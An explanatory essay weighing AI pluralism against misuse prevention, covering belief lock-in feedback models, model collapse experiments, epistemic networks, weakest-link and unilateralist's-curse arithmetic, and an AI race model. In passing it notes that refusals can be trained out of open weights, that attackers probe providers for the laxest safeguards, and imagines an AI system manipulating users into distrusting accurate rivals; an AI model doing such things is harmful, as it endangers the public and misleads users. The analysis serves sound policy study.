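# Plurality of AI systems and the prevention of misuse: does guarding against belief lock-in conflict with reducing catastrophic risk?

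## The two aims and the three design choices that affect both

People now ask AI systems many of the questions they once took to books, newspapers, search engines or one another. The systems discussed here are programs, such as chatbots, that write answers to whatever a user types. They are built on large language models, which are mathematical models fitted to huge amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, reports that at least 700 million people use leading systems every week.

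Two worries about AI lead people to favour different policies. One is that a society that takes its facts and moral advice from a few similar systems could settle on one set of beliefs and lose the means of revising it. People with this worry tend to favour many providers, freely downloadable models, and content rules that no single body writes. The other is that the same systems could help somebody build a weapon, and that each extra developer and each downloadable model makes this harder to prevent. People with this worry tend to favour few developers, closed systems and common rules. How far these policies conflict depends on exactly what each side fears and which policy is at issue.

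### Belief lock-in

Belief lock-in is a state in which a set of beliefs or values dominates and persists, and alternatives have become marginal or vanished. This definition follows *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025), which gives geocentrism as an example of a false belief a population might converge on, and slavery as an example of a harmful one.

Taken literally, that definition also counts the modern belief that the earth orbits the sun as locked in, and nobody objects to that. Lock-in becomes dangerous when people can no longer correct the belief. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill distinguished a belief that has survived every chance to refute it from one that people shield from refutation. He thought people could trust even Newton's physics as much as they did only because they were free to question it. About half a century later, physicists used that freedom to correct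 Newton with the theory of relativity.

Some lock-ins can be undone with long effort, because the alternatives survive in libraries, abroad or among a few dissenters. Others cannot be undone at all. Qiu and colleagues use the word in both senses. They first describe lock-in in terms of dominance and persistence, but the mathematical part of their paper defines it as the *irreversible* entrenchment of a belief.

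Most historical examples involved heavy losses. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill describes the Catholic crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It never returned, but the Catholic Church lost its religious monopoly in the Reformation.

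Irreversible lock-in would need new technology. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it feasible to preserve a chosen set of values and pursue it for millions of years, perhaps trillions. In MacAskill's retelling, a dominant power trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, gives it control over the police and the army, and stores copies in many places. From time to time, the power reloads the original to check whether later versions have drifted. The regime would then survive the deaths, disloyal successors and rebellions that ended earlier ones.

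The economist Robin Hanson doubts this. In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal yet still change their values, and that software decays even though it never dies.

Even if Hanson is right about immortality, lock-in that is hard to reverse might become irreversible in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He adds that the result is the same whether rulers cannot change course or *could* but never choose to.

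### How it could happen without force

An army destroyed the Cathars. A few widely trusted AI systems could narrow opinion with no force at all, and without anyone intending it.

Suppose many people ask one model about a disputed question. The model was trained on human writing and users' ratings of its answers, so its reply leans towards what many of those users already think. They take the reply for an independent opinion and become surer of their view. Their later writing and ratings reflect that added confidence, and the developer trains the next model on them. The users' opinion is then counted twice, once as their own and once as the model's confirmation of it. Qiu and colleagues express this loop in equations, in which enough mutual trust between users and model makes the whole group certain of something false.

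Qiu and colleagues contrast this with the recommendation systems of social media, which fit their suggestions to each person. Developers mostly train a language model on the feedback of all its users together, so any narrowing would affect the whole population instead of splitting it into separate bubbles. But people also check facts, and models can gain abilities from sources other than human opinion, both of which work against narrowing. They leave open whether these forces are stronger than the ones that cause it.

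The rules that a company gives its system can have this effect more directly. If those rules present one side of an unresolved dispute as settled, every user hears that side, and users with no other source have no reason to suspect that another side exists.

The remedy is usually called information pluralism, which means that people have access to, and actually use, several independent sources that differ in what they say. Apps that run on the same model don't meet this standard because they aren't independent, and neither do models that nobody uses. The opposite is monoculture, in which many people or institutions rely on the same system or on systems that make similar errors.

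### Misuse, disinformation and race risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues count fraud and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons as misuse. Disinformation, the deliberate spreading of falsehoods, is therefore one form of misuse. Race risk is the danger that competing developers cut safety work to avoid falling behind, even if none of them intends harm.

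These dangers differ greatly in size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), defines "civilizational devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (more than a billion people today) or a fall of over half in global output lasting more than a decade.

An engineered disease could plausibly reach that threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A cyberattack would reach the threshold only by disabling power, water or payments across many countries for a long time. Disinformation on its own seems unlikely to come near it. It might help to start a war, but the deaths would then result from the fighting. Disinformation also affects the other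 aim, because a campaign that convinced nearly everyone of one falsehood would be a step towards belief lock-in.

A race is risky because it makes other disasters more likely. Bostrom imagines that the builders of the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere, and knew they needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but fear of a German bomb might have led them to test anyway.

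### Three separate choices

One design choice is how many providers there should be. A provider is an organisation that offers an AI system to users, whether or not it trained the underlying model. The number of providers can therefore overstate the diversity of a market in which most of them resell the same model.

A second choice is whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Users can reach a closed model only through its provider's service, which lets the provider watch for abuse, bar a customer or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes weights gives up those powers over every copy that others hold. Companies and governments still disagree in 2026 about whether developers should publish the weights of the strongest models.

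Another design choice is the content policy, the rules for what an AI system will say, refuse or present as settled. The provider may write it alone, an industry may agree on it, a government may impose it, or users may adjust it for themselves. It contains two kinds of rule that people often confuse in public debate. A hazard rule forbids help with serious physical or cyber harm, such as making a weapon. A viewpoint rule covers opinions or contested claims. Most rules against disinformation are viewpoint rules, because somebody has to decide which contested claims are false.

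Mill drew much the same line. He held that a newspaper may print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. He opposed banning poisons, since they have honest uses, and he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale. But he would have allowed the law to require a warning label and a register in which the seller writes the time, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. A closed provider that keeps records of use resembles Mill's seller, but nobody is in a position to keep such records when people run an open-weight model themselves. Mill also warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crime more readily than the power to punish it. Almost any liberty can look like an aid to some offence, so a rule against hazards can grow into a rule against viewpoints.

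The three choices can be made independently. Five closed providers can share one content policy, because the law requires it or because they copy one another, and a user who tries all five then gets the same answer from each. One open-weight model can dominate the market, so that most people rely on the same source even though they are free to modify it. A single closed provider could let users choose among viewpoints while enforcing strict hazard rules for everyone.

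### The pluralist argument

Mill gave four grounds for leaving opinion free. An opinion that authorities suppress may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth. A true doctrine that nobody contests becomes a prejudice, and eventually a form of words with no hold on conduct. MacAskill adds a deadline to this. In a passage that heads the blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he likens society to hot glass that people can still shape but that may soon cool and set. The post describes as contentious his claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity". Put together, the argument runs:

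1. Every age has held beliefs that later ages found false or abhorrent, and the present age has no exemption.
2. People correct such errors through discussion, which works only if somebody still holds the opposing view and others hear it.
3. AI systems are becoming a main channel through which people meet claims and arguments. If the systems are few or alike, opposing views drop out of hearing although no law forbids them.
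4. Values are still open to change, but advanced AI may allow whoever is dominant to fix them for a very long time.
5. Nobody can know in advance that the beliefs dominant at that moment are the right ones, and a permanent mistake harms every later generation.
6. Therefore society should keep many providers, open weights and dispersed control over content policy, and should accept some danger as the price.

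The argument depends most on premise 3, an empirical claim about how AI systems and their users behave. The conclusion also assumes that the three arrangements would produce information pluralism, and other arrangements might produce it too. Mill wanted teachers to find some "contrivance" that would confront pupils with the case against their own beliefs when no real opponents remained, and a single well-designed AI system might do this.

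MacAskill does not rely on free competition either. In the passages of his 2022 book that Hanson quotes, he warns that the cultures best at growth or conquest could crowd out the rest, and he accepts a "lock-in paradox" in which society must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to restrain competition between values would probably make them converge much faster than competition would.

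### The restrictive argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he asks what would have happened if making a nuclear bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

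Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Some technologies could let a small group kill on a vast scale. Bostrom's example is a biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year.
2. In a large enough population, somebody would use such a technology.
3. Advanced AI could supply the expertise that such people now lack.
4. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can train the refusals out of them. Each further provider is another whose safeguards may fail, and another rival in a race.
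5. A single success could be catastrophic, so punishment afterwards is no remedy.
6. Therefore only a few closely supervised providers should offer the most capable models, in closed form and under common hazard rules.

As a hypothetical illustration of premise 2, suppose one person in a million would carry out such an attack if given the means. We would expect ten attackers if ten million people had the means, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of any attacker if a thousand people did.

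Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His closest policy proposal is in biology, where he would have a small number of closely monitored providers synthesise DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine. Extending this to AI models depends on premise 3, where the dispute is over marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. None of the premises supports common *viewpoint* rules.

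The two aims conflict more sharply over enforcement. Bostrom thinks that general protection against black balls would require real-time worldwide surveillance. MacAskill expects leaders to want such surveillance during rapid AI progress, partly to stop widely accessible bioweapons, and he fears that temporary measures like this could lead to permanent power. A successful attack would strengthen the leaders' case for surveillance, so pluralists have their own reason to prevent misuse.

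On each choice, the two sides predict the following:

| Choice | Effect on belief lock-in | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| More providers | Pluralist: lowers it, because users can compare answers. Restrictive: changes little if the models err alike. | Pluralist: changes little if all providers obey the same hazard rules. Restrictive: raises it, through weak safeguards and racing. |
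| Published weights | Pluralist: lowers it, because nobody can withdraw or rewrite every copy. Restrictive: changes little if most people stay with a few popular services. | Pluralist: adds little where other tools give the same help. Restrictive: raises it, because nobody can recall a dangerous model. |
| Content policy in many hands | Pluralist: lowers it, because no one body decides what counts as settled. Restrictive: may entrench falsehoods by easing disinformation. | Pluralist: changes little if only viewpoint rules vary. Restrictive: raises it if hazard rules vary too, because attackers pick the laxest system. |

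## Formal models of belief lock-in and the number of providers

The two sides disagree about whether more providers make belief lock-in less likely. Mathematical models can't establish how people and AI systems behave, but they show what each side has to assume. The most relevant is the feedback-loop model of Qiu and colleagues, which has a single AI adviser but whose equations extend easily to several.

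### The model with one adviser

A group of N agents, some human and some AI, want to estimate one number, such as the share of patients that a drug cures. In each round, every agent makes its own measurement, which has an independent random error with variance σ². An agent's *private belief* is the average of its own measurements so far. After t measurements, the precision of that average (one divided by its variance) is t/σ², so the agent's confidence should grow in proportion to the number of measurements.

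Agents also listen to one another. They never see anyone's private belief. They see only the *aggregate belief*, which already mixes an agent's own measurements with whatever it has heard. A listener combines the two by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, which here amounts to a weighted average where more precise beliefs count for more. If p is the precision of an agent's private belief and q the precision it claims for its aggregate belief, then

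qᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t+1) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(t)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the trust that agent i places in agent j. At 0, i ignores j or never hears from j. At 0.2, i treats j's belief as having a fifth of the precision that j claims. At 1, i accepts the claimed precision in full, and above 1, i trusts j more than itself. All the weights form a square table called the *trust matrix*.

Users count evidence twice when they mistake the adviser's answers for independent evidence. If a user's belief rests on five measurements, the adviser's next answer reflects some of them, and she counts those again. This happens even though everyone applies Bayes' rule correctly, because nobody knows where the evidence came from.

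This double counting does lasting damage only if the surplus confidence grows with each trip round the loop. The *spectral radius* of the trust matrix measures whether it does. Imagine giving every agent one unit of confidence and then applying the trust weights over and over, with no new measurements. The spectral radius is the factor by which confidence grows or shrinks per round in the long run. (Formally, it is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues.)

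Qiu and colleagues prove that when the spectral radius is below 1, every agent's belief converges on the truth with probability 1. When it is above 1, at least one agent's belief has probability 0 of doing so, and if the matrix is invertible the same goes for all of them. In the second case, precision from real measurements still grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, while precision from the loop grows exponentially. After enough rounds a new measurement hardly moves anyone. (The theorem as printed refers to the private belief, but that is an average of independent measurements and always converges on the truth. The proof deals with the aggregate belief, where the result makes sense.)

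When one adviser serves N−1 users who do not talk to each other, the adviser gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the adviser's belief a weight λ₂. A full trip from the users to the adviser and back multiplies confidence by (N−1)λ₁λ₂, and beliefs lock in when this product exceeds 1. (The spectral radius is the square root of the product because the trip takes two rounds.) In numerical tests, Qiu and colleagues found that a value of 0.9 led to the truth, 1.0 led towards it with too much confidence, and 1.1 led to a wrong number in all 15 runs. They call the condition weak because, with 100 users, any weights above 0.1 satisfy it.

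### How wrong the locked-in belief would be

With 100 users and both weights set at 0.2, the value is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, well over the threshold. If we run the equations forward from no evidence, after 20 rounds each user is as confident as if she had seen about a million measurements, although the whole group has made only 2,020. Her own 20 measurements then directly carry about 0.002 per cent of the weight in her belief, so she could keep measuring for the rest of her life without changing her mind.

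But "probability 0 of reaching the truth" means only that the belief never settles on exactly the right number, and it may settle very close. In this example, the early measurements of 100 people dominate the outcome, and their independent errors mostly cancel out, so the typical final error is less than a tenth of the typical error in one measurement. (These figures follow from the equations but do not appear in the paper.) The users would be far too confident, but their belief would be nearly right.

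The model is more worrying when people begin with the same error. Everyone who watched the sky saw the sun appear to go round the earth, so pooling more people's observations did nothing to correct geocentrism. Evidence against it came later, from better instruments. A loop like the one in the model would have left people too confident to take that evidence seriously.

### Several providers

Qiu and colleagues do not work out the case of several providers, so the calculation below applies their condition to it. The 100 users and the weights of 0.2 are kept to check whether the value exceeds 1 in each case.

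| Arrangement | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One provider with 100 users | 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 | Lock-in |
| Five separate providers with 20 users each | 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 | No lock-in |
| The same five, each also learning from each of the other four with weight u | 0.8 + 4u | Lock-in if u is above 0.05 |
| Five providers; each user splits her trust equally over all five, and each provider learns from all 100 users | 100 × 0.2 × (5 × 0.04) = 4 | Lock-in |
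| The same, but each provider also gives each user a fifth of the earlier weight | 100 × 0.04 × (5 × 0.04) = 0.8 | No lock-in |

Five providers with separate users escape lock-in because each loop is too small to sustain itself. The third row shows that a little learning from rivals can bring lock-in back. If 0.8 of a provider's confidence returns through its own users and u comes from each of its four rivals, confidence neither grows nor shrinks when 0.8 + 4u = 1, or u = 0.05. If u is 0.06, the total is 1.04 and lock-in returns, even though a developer gives a rival's model less than a third of the weight it gives a single user. Developers can learn from rivals by training on another model's answers, or on web pages that another model wrote. Measurements are needed to establish how alike real models have become as a result.

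The fourth row is awkward for pluralists, because these users do what pluralists recommend by consulting five sources and trusting none of them unduly. Yet the value is 4 again, since all five providers learn from the same 100 people and send the same opinions back. It falls to 0.8 only if each provider also gives each user less weight, as it might if people who spread their questions over five services gave each service a fifth as much feedback. In all of these cases, the value depends on how independent the providers' sources of feedback are, and the number of providers has no effect of its own.

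At weights of 0.2, lock-in begins once a provider has more than 25 users. Real services have hundreds of millions, so no feasible number of providers would bring each one under the threshold. The real weights must therefore be far smaller. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust shrinks as groups grow, and remark that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

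Splitting the market prevents lock-in only if a provider with fewer users also gives them less combined weight. In the first row, the provider gives its 100 users a combined weight of 20. Suppose each of the five smaller providers gives its 20 users the same combined weight. Each user then has a weight of 1, the value is 20 × 1 × 0.2 = 4, and all five groups lock in, each on its own number. Whether real training gives a smaller group of users less combined weight is an open empirical question.

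### What the equations omit

In the model with one adviser, users never talk to each other. Adding conversation to the equations can't weaken the loop, because an extra positive weight never lowers the spectral radius. With five separate providers, lock-in returns if each user gives the opinions of other users a combined weight above 0.2. But the equations can't represent people telling each other where they heard something, which lets a user discount a friend's opinion if she learns it came from the same chatbot.

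The model omits independent fact-checking for a similar reason. Users gather new evidence in every round but never use it to judge the adviser. A person who caught the adviser in repeated errors would presumably trust it less, and with one provider and 100 users, the loop dies out if that trust, λ₂, falls from 0.2 to below 0.05. Giving the adviser better evidence of its own would make the final error smaller but would not stop the loop, because that evidence also accumulates only in proportion to the number of rounds. To stop the loop, the developer would have to lower λ₁ by learning less from users' opinions.

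The equations also require a true number for people to measure. They apply to moral beliefs only by analogy.

### A simulation with language models

To study opinions in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, play 100 people and one "authority" that they all consulted. They took four topics from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. The topics were whether public discourse in America has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on political spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring.

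Every simulated person held a short statement of belief. The authority received the group's statements and gave an answer, and each person then updated their statement. The instructions described the authority as an expert, though its only information on the topic was the group's opinions and whatever the underlying model already contained. Another model rated each statement on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

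Opinion narrowed on all four topics and settled near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the group began as two opposed clusters with an overall average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs. Some simulated people switched sides, while others shifted to hedged statements, and how often they hedged depended on the model.

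The instructions may have produced some of this. They told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex, which discourages anyone from staying in the middle. They told the authority to pick one of the existing beliefs, so minority views could easily drop out. All 100 people were also copies of one model and shared its leanings, and no new evidence arrived during a run, a gap that Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. The simulation does show that a loop of this kind can narrow opinion expressed in words. With only one authority in it, it can't show whether several would have done better. (Qiu and colleagues also found signs of narrowing in real chat logs, which they call early-stage evidence.)

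### Models that train on each other's output

AI systems also influence one another without users when one model's text ends up in the next model's training data. Repeated training of this kind can cause *model collapse*, in which models lose rare information and make more errors. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tests whether several models withstand this better than one.

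Hodel and West divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text, about 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share and then generated new text. They pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the copies as training data for the next round, and continued for ten rounds. The total amount of text was the same in every arrangement, so each of the 16 models had only a sixteenth of it. After every round, they measured *perplexity* on Wikipedia articles kept out of training. Perplexity indicates how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

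A single model did best for the first three rounds with OPT models and the first two with GPT-2 models, but then deteriorated quickly. The 16 models began poorly because each had seen so little data, but they improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best in both families.

So an intermediate degree of diversity worked best, but the best number of models was not always four. It rose with the number of rounds, and for OPT it was still rising after ten rounds of a twenty-round run. When Hodel and West used models nearly three times as large, the best number over ten rounds was 16, the most they tried. Replacing a tenth of the training data with human text each round helped the single model most and narrowed the gap, but the best number still rose in much the same way.

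Independence mattered here too. Two identical models that both trained on all the text still collapsed. Two models that trained on different portions did better than two that trained on the same portion, and a pair from different families did better than a pair from the same family. Hodel and West suggest that a model gains little from text resembling its own output, while another model's text may contain something the first has lost.

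This result is compatible with the third row of the table, where learning from rivals brought lock-in back, because the two cases have different starting points. Hodel and West compare training on a mix of AI text with training on one model's output alone, which is the worst option available, and exchange between different models improves on that. Even so, the exchange reduced some of the differences that made it valuable. The spread of the models' perplexity scores, which Hodel and West read as a sign of diversity, narrowed over the ten rounds in every arrangement.

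The experiment differs greatly from the market for chatbots. Hodel and West think that leading models probably have trillions of parameters, compared with 125 million in their smallest ones. Perplexity measures how well a model fits Wikipedia's prose, and it may be a poor guide to which opinions survive. A company acting alone would also have little reason to divide the data, because doing so makes each model worse immediately, while the benefit comes only later and goes to everyone.

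### Does less communication help people find the truth?

Groups of human researchers can also settle too early on a mistaken view. Zollman (2007) used a computer model in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* to argue that a scientific community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that drug X works half the time. A new drug, Y, works 50.1 per cent of the time, but they know only that the figure is either 50.1 or 49.9. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that Y is better. In every round, she gives 1,000 patients the drug she prefers, then updates her belief on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Giving patients X produces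 no evidence about Y, so if an unlucky run of results persuades every doctor to drop Y, they will keep using the worse drug.

When every doctor sees every result, one misleading batch reaches them all at once. When each hears only from two neighbours in a ring, a few are likely to keep using Y long enough to show that it works. Zollman found that the ring reached the right answer more often but took longer.

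Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other numbers and found that the ring's advantage quickly disappears. With ten doctors, its lead was under two percentage points when Y worked 51 per cent of the time, and zero when Y worked 52.5 per cent. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1 per cent, the ring was right in 100 per cent of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12 per cent. But the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group needed 20, so the ring's patients would have waited about a hundred times as long for the better drug.

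The effect therefore occurs only when a question is hard, because the group is small, the data are thin or the options are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that let researchers keep sharing results, such as being more stubborn, continuing to test the less promising option, or demanding more data before abandoning it. In the 2016 preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called less communication "a robustly poor recommendation". The published article is milder and says only that confidence in the effect should fall to some degree. It also cites a model in which well-connected groups did better when biased participants tried to sway everyone else. This matters for disinformation, because isolation would make manipulation easier.

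The more durable finding is that diversity can help. Rosenstock and colleagues say that in all the models they discuss, a community needs a period of disagreement before it settles. Zollman (2025) reports in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, that diversity has consistently proved useful for difficult problems in models and experiments, but has little value for easy ones. If the same holds for AI, a variety of systems would help most with questions where evidence comes slowly and is hard to interpret, such as the long-run effects of a policy, and would do little for questions that any competent system can answer.

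A society with one dominant AI system resembles a star network, with everyone connected to the centre and fewer people comparing notes with each other. According to Zollman's survey, groups with very unequal connections often combine their information badly because they count the best-connected member's opinion too many times. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes an estimation experiment in which both centralized and decentralized groups lost diversity, but the centralized groups moved away from the truth while the decentralized ones moved towards it. The same paper found that biomedical claims from centralized communities were much less likely to replicate, because the experiments behind them were not independent. Pressure to conform makes the problem worse. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) discusses a model in which the opinions people state in a star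 network reveal especially little about what they really think.

A large exception is that, according to Zollman's survey, the most reliable networks give more connections to more reliable members. If an AI system is much more accurate than its users, putting it at the centre of the network improves the group's judgement, at least for now. The pluralist then has to argue that nobody can identify the subjects on which the system is wrong unless some people consult other sources.

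### Could many systems create many closed camps?

A market with several AI providers might produce several locked-in groups instead of one locked-in society. Gooen (2025) imagines this outcome in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a forum post he labels speculative fiction. In his scenario, by 2028 supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement use one reasoning system, the far left uses another, and people in the middle use a third. The most accurate system is slow, expensive and unpopular, and the MAGA system is good at making its users distrust the most accurate one. The systems bet against each other, so they come to agree about precise facts that will soon be settled. The less accurate systems develop worldviews on everything else that make such bets seem unimportant or that are hard to test. The systems then compete for people who have not yet chosen, until nearly everyone with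 resources is permanently committed to one of them.

The models allow this outcome, though the story is not evidence that it will happen. If both trust weights are 0.3 instead of 0.2, each of five separate providers with 20 users has a value of 20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8, and all five groups lock in, each on a different answer. Zollman's survey describes three quite different families of models that produce polarization in much the same way, when communities form whose members trust each other and distrust outsiders. This distrust does harm even if the groups eventually agree. The simulations in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) show that agents who discount their neighbours' evidence take longer to reach the truth, and Goldstone, Dubova and colleagues point out in *The Spread of Beliefs in Partially Modularized Communities* that echo chambers impede the spread of useful information between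 groups.

Pluralists can answer that having several camps preserves alternative beliefs. A person who loses faith in one camp can join another, and a later generation can compare the results. This is better than a single locked-in belief, but it does little for people who spend their lives in a camp that is wrong.

A stronger answer is that having fewer providers would not remove the cause. One company could create Gooen's camps alone by fitting its system to each user's politics. Qiu and colleagues observe that such personalization only turns one large echo chamber into many small ones. With a single user, their condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so either the user or the system, or both, must trust the other's belief more than its own evidence. A devoted user and a system that defers heavily to that user could meet this condition.

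Gooen's camps need some way to correct each other, which seems to conflict with the earlier result that learning from rivals restores lock-in. The conflict eases if the camps share evidence and not just conclusions. Zollman's doctors share their results, so nobody counts the same patient twice, whereas the agents in Qiu and colleagues' model share only conclusions, without showing what went into them. Rival AI systems that showed their sources could therefore correct one another without merging into one loop. This would work best for claims that people can check. On other claims, Gooen's camps might last as long as their members kept trusting the systems they had chosen.

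## Formal models of misuse and racing, and how developers have behaved

In the feedback-loop model, adding providers had no effect on belief lock-in unless their sources of feedback were independent. For misuse, however, the number of providers matters in itself, because an attacker needs only one system that helps.

### The weakest link

Suppose each provider has a 5 per cent chance, in any year, of a serious safeguard failure, such as a flaw that lets users obtain working instructions for a weapon. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of five providers fails in a given year is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). With twenty providers, it is about 64 per cent.

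Whether this matters depends on who gets hurt. If a failure exposes only the provider's own customers, such as by leaking their conversations, then splitting the customers equally among five providers makes accidents more frequent but smaller, and the expected number of victims stays the same. But somebody who wants a weapon can switch to whichever provider has failed, and the victims may not be customers of any provider.

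An attacker also doesn't have to wait for a random failure. He can try each provider in turn, so four strict providers give little protection if a fifth is lax. (How often attackers really do this is a matter for misuse tests and incident records.)

Five providers would be as safe as the single provider if each cut its yearly risk from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. A shared hazard rule might achieve that and would leave each provider free to set its own viewpoint rules.

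### The unilateralist's curse

A developer may also release something dangerous deliberately, in the sincere belief that it is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any one member of a group can act for everybody. Each member estimates the value of the action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each of N members has an independent chance p of misjudging it, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

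P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of five developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one will wrongly release it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The outcome depends on the most optimistic developer, even if the average judgement is sensible and no developer is selfish or biased.

In one of their historical cases, people took a catastrophic risk for a pluralist reason. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept the secret. The staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but argued that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

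The curse is worst when nobody can undo the action, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. The number of developers able and willing to publish the weights of a dangerous model therefore matters more than the number selling access to one.

The chance of a wrong release is 41 per cent if the five developers make their mistakes independently. It would fall to 10 per cent if they all relied on the same safety test and always reached the same verdict, and to about 25 per cent if they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half.

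This is uncomfortable for pluralists, who worry about developers making the same mistakes. But correlation doesn't make any developer's judgement more accurate. Each is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, and when one is wrong they all are, so no developer is left to object.

A better remedy is for developers to judge independently but decide jointly. If the same five developers voted and accepted the majority's verdict, a wrong release would require at least three of them to be mistaken, which has a probability of about 0.9 per cent. That is far lower than the risk when all five act alone, and also lower than the 10 per cent risk when one developer decides for everyone. In simulations by Bostrom and colleagues, majority voting also came close to what an all-knowing decider would achieve. Their slogan for this approach is "comply in action, defy in thought". They cite a precedent from 1974,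 when a large group of American microbiologists stopped recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which agreed on guidelines.

A vote is useless if one participant intends to go ahead regardless of the result. Where no vote is possible, a careful developer can allow for the curse by requiring stronger evidence before it acts. In an example where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should proceed if its estimate is above 0. With two actors the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to treat the curse as a flaw in every group of agents.

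Caution can go wrong in the same way. If any of five developers could veto a *beneficial* release, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they would block 41 per cent of such releases. Deference to the group also has a drawback that Mill would have recognised. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones, and that a fair vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have supported him. A hazard rule needs neither reply, because the public loses very little if a majority of insiders can suppress a recipe for a pathogen, but a great deal if they can suppress evidence about a war.

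### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who have a motive to be careless, which the analysis so far has left out. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

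A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

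Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ.
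- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity.

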